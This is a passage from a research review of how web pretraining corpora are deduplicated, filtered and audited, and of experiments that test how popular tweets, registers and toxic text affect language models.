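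Exact deduplication removes only identical documents. Soldaini and colleagues used it on Reddit partly to reduce "copypasta", blocks of text that users paste into many threads as a joke. If a user changes one name in the joke, this method keeps the altered copy.

MinHash, a method that FineWeb's builders used, also finds near-copies. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measures similarity as the number of sequences two documents share, divided by the number of different sequences in both together. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the software computes 112 short fingerprints for each document, in 14 groups of eight. Any one fingerprint matches between two documents with a probability equal to their similarity s. The software treats them as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group, so

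chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two documents that are 50% similar have a 5% chance of being matched as copies. The chance rises to 77% at 75% similarity and more than 99.9% at 90%. The software then keeps one document at random from each cluster of copies.

The method works well for reposts but not for quotations. If a 700-word article quotes a viral post of 100 words in full, the two documents are only about 14% similar, and the software will almost certainly keep both. If a hundred different articles quote the post, the training data can contain it a hundred times. Dolma's builders also removed repeated paragraphs from web pages, which catches an unaltered quotation if it fills a paragraph.

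The effect of deduplication also depends on which documents the software compares. In an example with invented numbers, a viral text is on 50 sites and an ordinary text is on one. Each page has a 20% chance of being in each of 20 snapshots, and the software recognises every copy.

| Scope of deduplication | Copies of the viral text | Copies of the ordinary text | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
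| None | 200 | 4 | 50 times |
| Within each of 100 random parts of the pooled data | 87 | 3.9 | 22 times |
| Within each snapshot | 20 | 4 | 5 times |
| Across all snapshots | 1 | 1 | None |

Removing duplicates within each snapshot leaves at most one copy of the viral text per snapshot. More copies of it still remain in total, because a text on 50 sites is almost certain to appear in every snapshot, while the ordinary text is missing from most of them. Only deduplication across all sites and snapshots removes the extra weight completely.

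Penedo and colleagues deduplicated 96 snapshots against one another, working from the newest to the oldest. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data with all its duplicates. To find out why, they trained one model on what remained of a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, after deduplicating that text, and the model trained on the removed text was better.

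A page from 2013 remained only if no later snapshot contained a copy, so deduplication kept the pages that soon vanished. These included more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. The researchers therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results. They suspect the main benefit comes from removing text with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing text with fewer than about a hundred copies can do harm. A viral story on 50 sites would often fall into the second group.

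Li and colleagues divided DCLM's data into 100 parts and removed duplicates within each part. When they later ran MinHash over the whole finished corpus as a check, it marked 85% of the 3.2 billion documents for removal. Some of these documents had stayed in because the original deduplication used a different method, which defines duplicates differently. The remaining copies didn't seem to hurt the models' test results, so builders who care only about those results have little reason to remove them.

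## What audits find in the finished corpora

Anyone can download an open corpus, take a random sample and count what is in it. Such an audit measures the combined result of ranking, deletion, crawling and filtering, but not what each stage contributed. The samples are usually large enough to make sampling error small. The main source of error is labelling, because auditors rely on language models to classify millions of pages.

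### Blogs, shops and comment threads

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. They had removed obvious junk and duplicates but hadn't yet applied a quality classifier. A format describes a page's style, purpose and venue, so it is close to a register. Llama 3.1, a large language model, labelled a small part of the data, and a much smaller model trained on those labels labelled the rest.

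Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9% of the corpus, followed by product pages (11.5%), news articles (9.0%) and comment sections (8.3%, including discussion forums). Listicles, such as "Top 10" articles, made up 3.1%. Entertainment was the largest topic, at 8.1%, just ahead of politics at 7.9%.

The small model agreed with Llama on 91.8% of formats and 93.5% of topics. But this test left out the pages where Llama was unsure, about a fifth of the total for formats. The researchers don't report how often human readers would agree with either model.

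Another classifier gives a fairly similar figure for discussion. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) labels 6.5% of a large English web collection as interactive discussion, 5.4% as opinion and 18.1% as narrative. Conversation between users therefore seems to make up less than a tenth of this kind of web text. The amount of opinion is harder to estimate because Wettig and colleagues have no category for it and class both political rants and gardening diaries as personal blogs.

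### How quality filters change the mix

Wettig and colleagues then applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM quality classifiers to the same corpus. For each classifier, they kept the highest-scoring pages, totaling about 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus. Comparing the mix before and after gives selection ratios for this one stage.

| Category | Share before | After FineWeb-Edu (ratio) | After DCLM (ratio) |
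| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% (0.65) | 26.0% (1.18) |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% (0.73) | 3.9% (0.41) |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.51) | 12.4% (1.56) |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% (0.90) | 3.1% (1.00) |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% (1.92) | 5.1% (1.44) |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.80) | 6.9% (1.98) |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% (3.87) | 4.9% (1.86) |
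| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.18) | 8.8% (1.09) |
| Politics (topic) | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.08) | 12.4% (1.65) |

Both classifiers favour text that explains things, but only DCLM's also favours conversation. It kept about 22% of the text in comment sections and only 6.5% of the text in news articles. This fits its training, since half of its good examples were Reddit answers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 8% of the comment text and 11% of the news.

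Topics and formats were nearly independent in the unfiltered corpus. If they stayed independent after filtering, political comment threads would rise from about 0.7% of the text to 1.5% with DCLM's classifier and fall to 0.4% with FineWeb-Edu's. Two teams that start from the same crawl could therefore end up with one having about four times the other's share of political comment threads, which are among the most likely places to find outrage.

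However, a filter that keeps more comment threads may still select the calmer ones. Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each classifier's benefit came from its mix of categories alone, by copying the mix and choosing pages at random within each category. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in models' average test results, but only 35% of DCLM's. DCLM's benefit seems to depend more on which pages its classifier picks within a category, so the comment threads it keeps may differ a lot from typical ones. The annotated corpus is public, so researchers could settle the question by running an outrage classifier on the threads that each filter kept and rejected.

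### Politically loaded documents

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random documents from several corpora, excluding code, mathematics and languages other than English. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with neutral covering both centrist and non-political text.

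| Pretraining corpus | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 (used for Olmo 3) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% |
| RefinedWeb (used for Falcon 2) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% |
| The Pile (used for Pythia) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all three corpora, by a factor of 1.8 in Dolma 3 and 2.6 in the Pile. Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb also contained more articles from left-leaning news outlets than from right-leaning ones, a comparison that doesn't depend on the language models' classifications.

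The exact shares are less certain. On news articles that people had labelled, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the audit may undercount left-leaning text. But the models also mislabelled about 8% of the other articles as left-leaning, which could inflate the count. At that rate, they would have labelled at least 8% of Dolma 3 left-leaning, more than twice the share they did label. Error rates measured on political news clearly don't carry over to ordinary web pages, where most documents are easy to recognise as neutral. Still, left-leaning text is so rare in the corpus that even a small rate of false positives would account for much of the count.

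Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that politically one-sided sites supply 31% of the tokens in a recent release of FineWeb. They classified sites by who shares them, whereas Ceron and colleagues classified documents by what they say, so the two results need not conflict. A recipe on a site that mostly Republicans share counts as one-sided in the first study and neutral in the second.

The share of documents with a political leaning helps put a rough limit on political hostility, though leaning isn't the same as anger. About 6% of the sampled Dolma 3 documents leaned left or right. In the audit of 806 Twitter users, 46% of the political tweets in ranked feeds attacked the other side. If the same proportion of the political documents in Dolma 3 did so, these hostile documents would make up less than 3% of the sample. The real figure is probably lower, because many of the political documents are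 likely to be calmer than tweets chosen for engagement.

### Toxic pages

Audits for toxicity go back further. RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) examined OpenWebText, a replica of the corpus that OpenAI built from links on Reddit. It found toxic passages, articles from unreliable news sites and pages shared on banned subreddits. It scored toxicity with Perspective API, a moderation tool that works best on short comments.

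*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested that tool on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. The tool found only 51% of the toxic pages, partly because it wasn't designed for some of the harms in the test, such as conspiracy theories. The researchers then wrote instructions for GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and had it classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, separating pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it.

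| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Promote hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Discuss hate or violence without promoting it | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual, and only about one in twenty promotes hate or violence, so an overall toxicity figure is a poor measure of outrage. C4's filtering halved the share of toxic pages, mainly by removing sexual ones, but the share that promotes hate or violence was slightly higher in both filtered corpora than in the raw crawl.

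The odds that a page discusses hate or violence are about three times as high in FineWeb as in the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute the general rise in such discussion to the loss of shopping sites, which raised the share of news, law and health pages. This group would probably include both a polite but furious article about a massacre and a neutral encyclopedia entry on it, and the audit doesn't distinguish the two.

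The category closest to outrage, pages that promote hate or violence, also has one of the highest error rates. Among the experts' pages, GPT-4o found 61% of those in this category, and 27% of the pages it placed there didn't belong. It often confused reports of hateful statements with the statements themselves. Because the filtered corpora contain more news, such mistakes could easily produce a difference between 0.2% and 0.3%.

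### Emotion and certainty

Researchers have rarely measured emotion in a large training corpus. The best evidence comes from a study of storytelling. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to rate about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma. The ratings included how central conflict and a character's emotions were to each passage, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

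Most passages scored close to 1 on both. The researchers deliberately included extra passages that looked like stories, so scores for Dolma as a whole are probably even lower. Reddit posts and old books scored high on conflict, while Wikipedia scored low. Reddit text also varied more from document to document than the corpus overall, so a builder who adds more of it can't predict the tone from the average.

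But "conflict" here includes struggles with oneself, with an institution or with the physical world, so a calm account of a difficult climb could score higher than an angry slogan. The classifier's scores also differed from a human annotator's by 0.57 points on average, a large gap when most scores are near the bottom of the scale. Dolma's builders had already removed short Reddit comments and those with low vote scores, so the result can't show whether popular comments contain more conflict than unpopular ones.

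*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a simpler measure, the share of words that express each of six emotions. Emotional words made up a larger share of the BabyLM corpus, a small collection for training models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, than of the corpus used to train BERT, an older language model. The gap was widest for joy and surprise. Neither corpus resembles a modern web crawl, so the result provides little evidence about angry web pages.

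Counts of certainty are even harder to interpret. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that the phrases "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions in pretraining data, but only 104 times in answers. Questioners often use "I'm sure" to admit ignorance or to show that they belong to a group, as in "I'm sure this is obvious to everyone here". A simple count of such phrases would therefore make a forum full of confused beginners look overconfident.

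Hedges pose a similar problem. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. The paper's own counts in several corpora show that how often uncertainty expressions appear depends strongly on the type of text. A filter that replaces news with academic papers could therefore change how many hedges a model is trained on, even if it doesn't score pages on hedging.

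Nobody appears to have published a similar count of clickbait or staged anecdotes in a training corpus. The closest category in these audits is the listicle, which also covers lists that aren't clickbait, such as a list of the ten longest rivers.

### How much of the crawl is still human

Any audit of tone in recent snapshots also has to deal with text that people didn't write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

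AI detectors make many mistakes, and the researchers corrected for them. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the chance that a detector flags an AI page, and f the chance that it flags a human one, then

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and so

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

To estimate f, the researchers counted flags on pages crawled before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English pages from that period. It correctly flagged about 72.5% of labelled AI text. If it flagged 27% of English pages today, the true share would be (27 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or 33%. The study's model relies on the same idea but lets error rates vary by language, page length and type of site. Its estimate for English pages is 32.8%.

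The correction is less secure for other languages. The detector missed almost two thirds of the AI text in a multilingual test that didn't include French, Spanish or Japanese. It also wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mix English with another language. Such pages are a quarter of the total, so the overall estimate depends heavily on the correction for them. The study covers only pages with at least 500 characters of text, which excludes about 42% of what Common Crawl captures.

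Well-linked sites contain less AI text. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank. Like harmonic centrality, PageRank measures a domain's position in the web of links, and it gives a higher score to domains that many other high-scoring domains link to. Among the most central domains, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% among the least central. The gap barely changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and endings such as .com or .gov. The two least central groups of domains accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since 2021.

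A corpus builder who favours central sites will therefore get a higher proportion of human writing, but the most central group supplies only 2.7% of the pages. Using older snapshots avoids AI text more effectively. A corpus that combines all of Common Crawl's snapshots should also contain a much smaller share of AI text than the 2026 snapshot.

The study puts human articles polished by a chatbot in the same category as articles a chatbot wrote from scratch, so at least 76% of pages show no AI involvement, but the other 24% aren't all machine-written. It also doesn't compare the tone of the two groups. If chatbots write more calmly than people do, the share of outrage in new snapshots could fall even though human writers are as angry as before. Someone comparing a 2016 snapshot with a 2026 one could then mistake the effect of chatbots for a change in what engagement ranking rewards.

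### The missing baseline

An audit measures the odds of a trait in the finished corpus, but it can't show whether the path to the corpus favoured that trait unless we also know the odds in everything people wrote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit finds that 5% of the documents in a corpus are outraged. If 10% of everything people wrote was outraged, the stages together had a selection ratio of 0.47, so they reduced the share of outrage. If only 2% was, the ratio was 2.6, so they increased it.

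Nobody has a sample of everything people have written. Even the current web has no complete list of pages to sample from, as Visokay and colleagues point out, and Common Crawl covers the web incompletely and unevenly. Researchers can compare the raw crawl with a filtered corpus, as Wettig and colleagues did, but this measures only the effect of filtering. For studying selection before the crawl, the best substitute for such a sample is a platform that publishes its full stream of posts. Brady, Doyle and colleagues compared Bluesky's full stream with what users saw in their feeds, but did not compare it with what a crawler collected.

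The corpora also rarely record how many likes or views a page received, so an auditor who finds an angry blog post can't tell how widely it was read. Dolma's Reddit comments have vote scores, but the builders kept only comments that met a minimum score, so popular comments are overrepresented.

No study appears to have followed posts with known engagement into a training corpus. Researchers could take a few hundred thousand public posts from a site that allows crawlers, record their likes, and search for their URLs and exact wording in later Common Crawl snapshots and in corpora built from them. The search would also find copies and quotations on other sites, which may be the main way viral posts enter a corpus.

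Even the total amount of social media text in current models' training data is uncertain. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) explains that companies often keep their data secret, and that the share depends on what they crawl, how they filter and deduplicate it, and how much weight they give each source. These audits cover only open corpora, so a small share of comment threads there doesn't imply a small share in the data of companies that own or license social media posts.

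## Whether the skew reaches the models

A skewed corpus may not produce a skewed model. To find out, researchers have to train models on different texts and compare the results. Nobody appears to have done this with two versions of a whole web corpus, one shaped by engagement ranking and one not. Experiments so far have varied the amount of one kind of text, such as popular tweets, text in a single register or toxic forum posts.

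### Extra training on popular tweets

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, first released in October 2025, describes the most direct test, because its researchers selected text by engagement. They used continual pretraining, which is further next-token training of an already trained model, on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B (the last number is the parameter count in billions).

The text came from a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023. "Junk" tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, which put them in the top 3% for popularity. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The control tweets came to only 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers cut the junk set to the same size. They trained each model on junk, control tweets or a mixture, going through the text three times. This continual pretraining damaged the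 models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers then briefly trained them on example requests and answers, which is called instruction tuning.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The reasoning test consists of school science questions with an instruction to think step by step. The long-text test checks whether the model can find and combine facts in about 4,000 tokens of text. Higher scores for harmful requests mean the model complies more.

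| Share of junk | Reasoning | Long texts | Harmful requests | Psychopathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tweets at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| 0% (control tweets only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

With 1,172 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the fall in reasoning from 72.1 to 57.2 is too large to come from the choice of test questions. The loss of 0.9 points at 20% junk is well within that error. A corpus builder who let viral tweets make up a fifth of a similar update might notice no difference in reasoning.

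Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. Its score on the reasoning test was 14.9 points lower after training on all junk than after training on all control, while the other models' scores were only 3.9 to 6.7 points lower. The researchers later trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on junk, and its score on the same science questions without step-by-step reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They report no control-trained model of that size, so some of this loss may come from the extra training itself.

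The personality results are the weakest part. They come from a multiple-choice test in which the model chooses what to do in various situations. Training on control tweets raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half the rise from training on the junk set of viral posts. Qwen3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to 0.8 after control tweets and to 2.1 after junk. Because the score can move this far in either direction after a little training on tweets, these results don't show that popular posts give models a dark personality.

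### Is popularity to blame?

The junk tweets were both short and popular, so the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with each criterion on its own. The table shows the difference between junk-trained and control-trained models.

| Tweets selected by | Reasoning | Long texts | Harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length alone | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity alone | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
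| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity alone produced the largest gap in reasoning. The training text doesn't include the number of likes, so popular tweets must differ from ignored ones in their wording, subjects or authors. In samples of 5,000 tweets from each main set, the junk tweets scored higher for anger (0.016 against 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1) and for negative sentiment (0.175 against 0.058), and used "I" and "me" about four times as often. But this compares short popular tweets with long ignored ones, so length may explain some of the difference. The anger scores are also very low in both sets, so anger probably didn't cause most of the damage.

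The control tweets were unusual too. About a fifth of them nearly duplicated another tweet in the set, compared with 6% of the junk tweets. Perhaps many were advertisements or automated posts, which tend to be long and polite and get little engagement. The paper therefore also reports comparisons with a random sample of tweets and the web corpus C4.

| Llama 3 8B after training on | Reasoning | Long texts | Harmful requests |
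| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Long ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

Random tweets are the best baseline for engagement ranking, because ranking would turn a typical sample of tweets into a more popular one. Against that baseline, training on junk tweets lowered reasoning scores by 9.6 points instead of 14.9, and long-text scores by 5.4 points instead of 18.7. The result for harmful requests reverses when tweets are selected by popularity alone. Llama scored 71.2 after training on those tweets and 83.1 after training on random ones, and lower scores are safer. The better comparison still supports the claim that popular tweets harm reasoning, but not the claim that popularity makes a model less safe.

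Much of the lost reasoning was a change in how Llama answered. The junk-trained model got 501 science questions wrong and gave no reasoning in 75% of those answers. A version trained on tweets selected only for being short got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning in 30% of them. When the test didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the gap between the junk-trained and control models was only 4.6 points. When a stronger model pointed out the missing steps and Llama tried again, it eventually skipped steps about as rarely as the original model.

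However, the change was hard to train away. The researchers gave the junk-trained model ten times as much instruction tuning, using 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, and it still scored 17.3 points below the original model on the reasoning test. Further training on C4 helped less.

The size of the damage also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers. At a tenth of the rate, the gap between the junk-trained and control-trained models on long texts shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points, while the gap on science questions without step-by-step reasoning stayed at about 4. At ten times the rate, even the control-trained model scored only 40.3 on long texts. The paper gives one score per condition, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary across training runs with different random seeds.

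Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. A good one would compare popular and ignored tweets of the same length by the same people, repeat each training run several times, and mix the tweets into ordinary text. In this experiment, the models trained on nothing but tweets just before the test, whereas in pretraining a viral tweet is mixed with trillions of tokens of other text. The researchers calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of the Pile, but that figure depends on a broad definition, and the Pile has no collection of tweets. Their experiment is closer to what happens when a company updates a finished model on posts from its own platform.

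### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues sorted a large English web collection by register and trained models from scratch on the sorted text. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. When a register had fewer tokens than that, they repeated some of its text. The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

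| Training text | Tokens available | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 70 billion | 46.5% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | – | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 781 billion | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 416 billion | 44.7% |
| How-to guides | 100 billion | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 545 billion | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 695 billion | 43.7% |
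| Interactive discussion | 314 billion | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 32 billion | 42.2% |
| News only | 404 billion | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 421 billion | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 306 billion | 37.4% |
| Songs and poems | 20 billion | 35.8% |

Opinion came fourth, almost tied with how-to guides and nearly three points ahead of news. This goes against the usual assumption that edited journalism is better training text than people's views. The low score for news is consistent with DCLM's quality classifier, which rejected most news articles. But the classifier also favoured comment threads, and discussion scored poorly here.

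Myntti and colleagues then mixed the best registers in equal parts. A model trained on three instructive and descriptive kinds of text scored 46.6%. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best in the study and about a point above a model trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative as well lowered it to 47.2%, and adding forum discussion lowered it to 46.4%.

The harm may have come from diluting the other parts of the mixture rather than from the discussion text itself. All parts had equal shares, so adding discussion cut opinion and each of the others from a fifth of the mixture to a sixth. With only one model for each mixture, a difference of less than a point could also be partly luck. The large gaps between registers are more convincing.

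The opinion register includes product reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, and most of that text may be calm, so these results don't show that outrage is good for models. Opinion text helped most on tests of common sense, social situations and working out whom a pronoun refers to. People giving their opinions often explain what somebody did and why, which could plausibly help with such questions whether or not the writer is angry.

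The same caution applies to removing social text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile, leaving out one kind of source each time. Removing social sources, which made up only 1% of the corpus under their narrower grouping, raised average performance on 27 question-answering datasets by just 0.4 points. Removing OpenWeb, a collection of pages linked on Reddit that made up 7% of the corpus, lowered performance by 1.4 points. The pages Reddit users had selected were therefore useful, although removing the same amount of text from books lowered performance more.

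### Why accuracy doesn't measure tone

On a typical multiple-choice test, software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability. The model doesn't have to write a sentence, so one that answers open questions about politics with angry rants would get the same accuracy score as a polite model with the same knowledge.

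Accuracy also doesn't measure how certain a model is. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%. Two models that choose a wrong option with those probabilities also score the same, although the second model's error is much worse for somebody who relies on its confidence. The experiments on central and peripheral hosts in *Hubs or Fringes* have this limitation, as do most comparisons of quality filters.

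To measure a model's tone, researchers have to let it write freely or continue a given opening, and then rate the output. Toxicity researchers have done this for years, so the effect of toxic training text is much better known than the effect of outraged text.

### Toxic text in pretraining

A base model has finished pretraining but hasn't yet gone through post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that base models can produce toxic text even without a prompt, and linked this to toxic passages in the web text used for training. Further training on cleaner text reduced unprompted toxicity, but the models still wrote toxic continuations of some prompts.

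*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested how toxic training text affects models by filtering C4 with a toxicity classifier at several levels of strictness. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity. Removing the most toxic 5% of the corpus lowered average question-answering performance by 0.7 points, and removing the most toxic 39% lowered it by 2.7. Having less text may explain some of that loss, but it can't explain all of it, because removing the *least* toxic 8% raised performance by 1.7 points.

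Some of the toxic documents in that study were books rather than angry forum posts. Books scored highest for both toxicity and profanity because novels contain swearing and sex, but they also scored high for quality. The models generated more toxic text when the researchers removed either low-quality or high-quality pages. Filters for educational content may work differently, since *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that educational content tends to be less toxic.

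In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to training data on purpose. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus, depending on the version. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the toxic text didn't replace clean text, and trained each version twice. Then they applied several methods of reducing toxicity. The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

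| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan posts was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model with the same treatment. The difference was largest for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, and small for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers.

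Li and colleagues explain this by how the model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal numbers, and steering pushes those numbers away from the "toxic" direction while the model writes. If that direction overlaps with the direction of something useful, the push damages both. The researchers measure this overlap as

entanglement of a concept = largest |cos θ| with any other concept

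where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 0, a push along one direction leaves all the others alone. At 0.8, a push of 1 also moves some other concept by 0.8. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and only four internal dimensions, entanglement fell for a rare concept as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers could also pick out toxic text from the internal numbers more accurately if the models had trained on 4chan.

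Strong steering damaged general prediction more in the 4chan-trained model than in the clean one, so the 7.1 in the table overstates the benefit. At moderate strengths, the 4chan-trained model still did better. Weak steering gave it about the same toxicity (20.1) as medium steering gave the clean model (20.4), with less damage to its predictions. The advantage under steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data. In a test of 200 adversarial prompts under strong steering, 38.5% broke the safeguards of the 4chan-trained model and 46% broke those of the clean model, a difference that could be due to chance.

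Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found that deleting harmful pages from the pretraining data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, gave them safety training, then tuned them on harmless mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for models pretrained on unfiltered data and 43.8% for models pretrained only on the pages rated safest. Rewriting the milder harmful pages to explain the danger reduced the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding texts about why harmful acts are wrong brought it to 20.0%.

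The rewriting result agrees with *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which rewrote toxic passages in a corpus and got much less toxic models with almost no loss on other tasks. Rewriting a page instead of deleting it lets the model still learn about the page's subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) kept dangerous biological knowledge out of a model by filtering, and speculates that bad data helps only with tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

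These experiments suggest that if ranking adds hostile text to a corpus, the base model will probably write more of it, but the finished model won't necessarily do so and might even be easier for a developer to control. However, the 4chan abuse they used is far cruder than the polite outrage that does well in feeds. Its share of the training data was also much larger than any that audits have found in web corpora, where pages that promote hate or violence make up about 0.3%.

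### Certainty and post-training

Overconfidence is the skew with the strongest rival explanation. Researchers usually measure it by calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. To get a single figure, they sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

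where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. If a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and gets 70 right, its error is 0.2.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. The base models gave high-confidence wrong answers only 38 to 104 times, at most 0.5% of the time. Post-training made such errors much more common and raised the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was built on the same web text before and after post-training, so that text can't explain the change.

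Pretraining produces good calibration because of how it scores predictions. Suppose the next word is "yes" in a fraction q of similar cases, and the model gives it probability p. The average loss is

loss = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, an honest 0.7 costs 0.61 and an overconfident 0.95 costs 0.93. Statisticians call this a proper loss. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but DPO doesn't. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), researchers compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while the version with DPO was much worse. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, as long as they answered immediately. When they reasoned step by step, they were too cautious rather than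 too confident.

Some evidence points to causes other than preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found instruction tuning and machine-written training data to be the main causes of overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) identifies the chat format as another cause, because models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

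Raters may add to the problem by marking down hedged answers. A person who compares "It was 1912" with "It was probably 1912, but I'm not sure" may prefer the first if both seem correct, and preference training would then teach the model to drop the hedge. That is plausible, but none of these calibration studies isolates raters' reactions to hedging. If developers take preferences from public votes, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2021, the tastes of online audiences could also reach the model through preference training, without affecting the pretraining corpus.

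Test scoring gives developers another reason to encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and silence earns nothing. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when

p > c / (1 + c)

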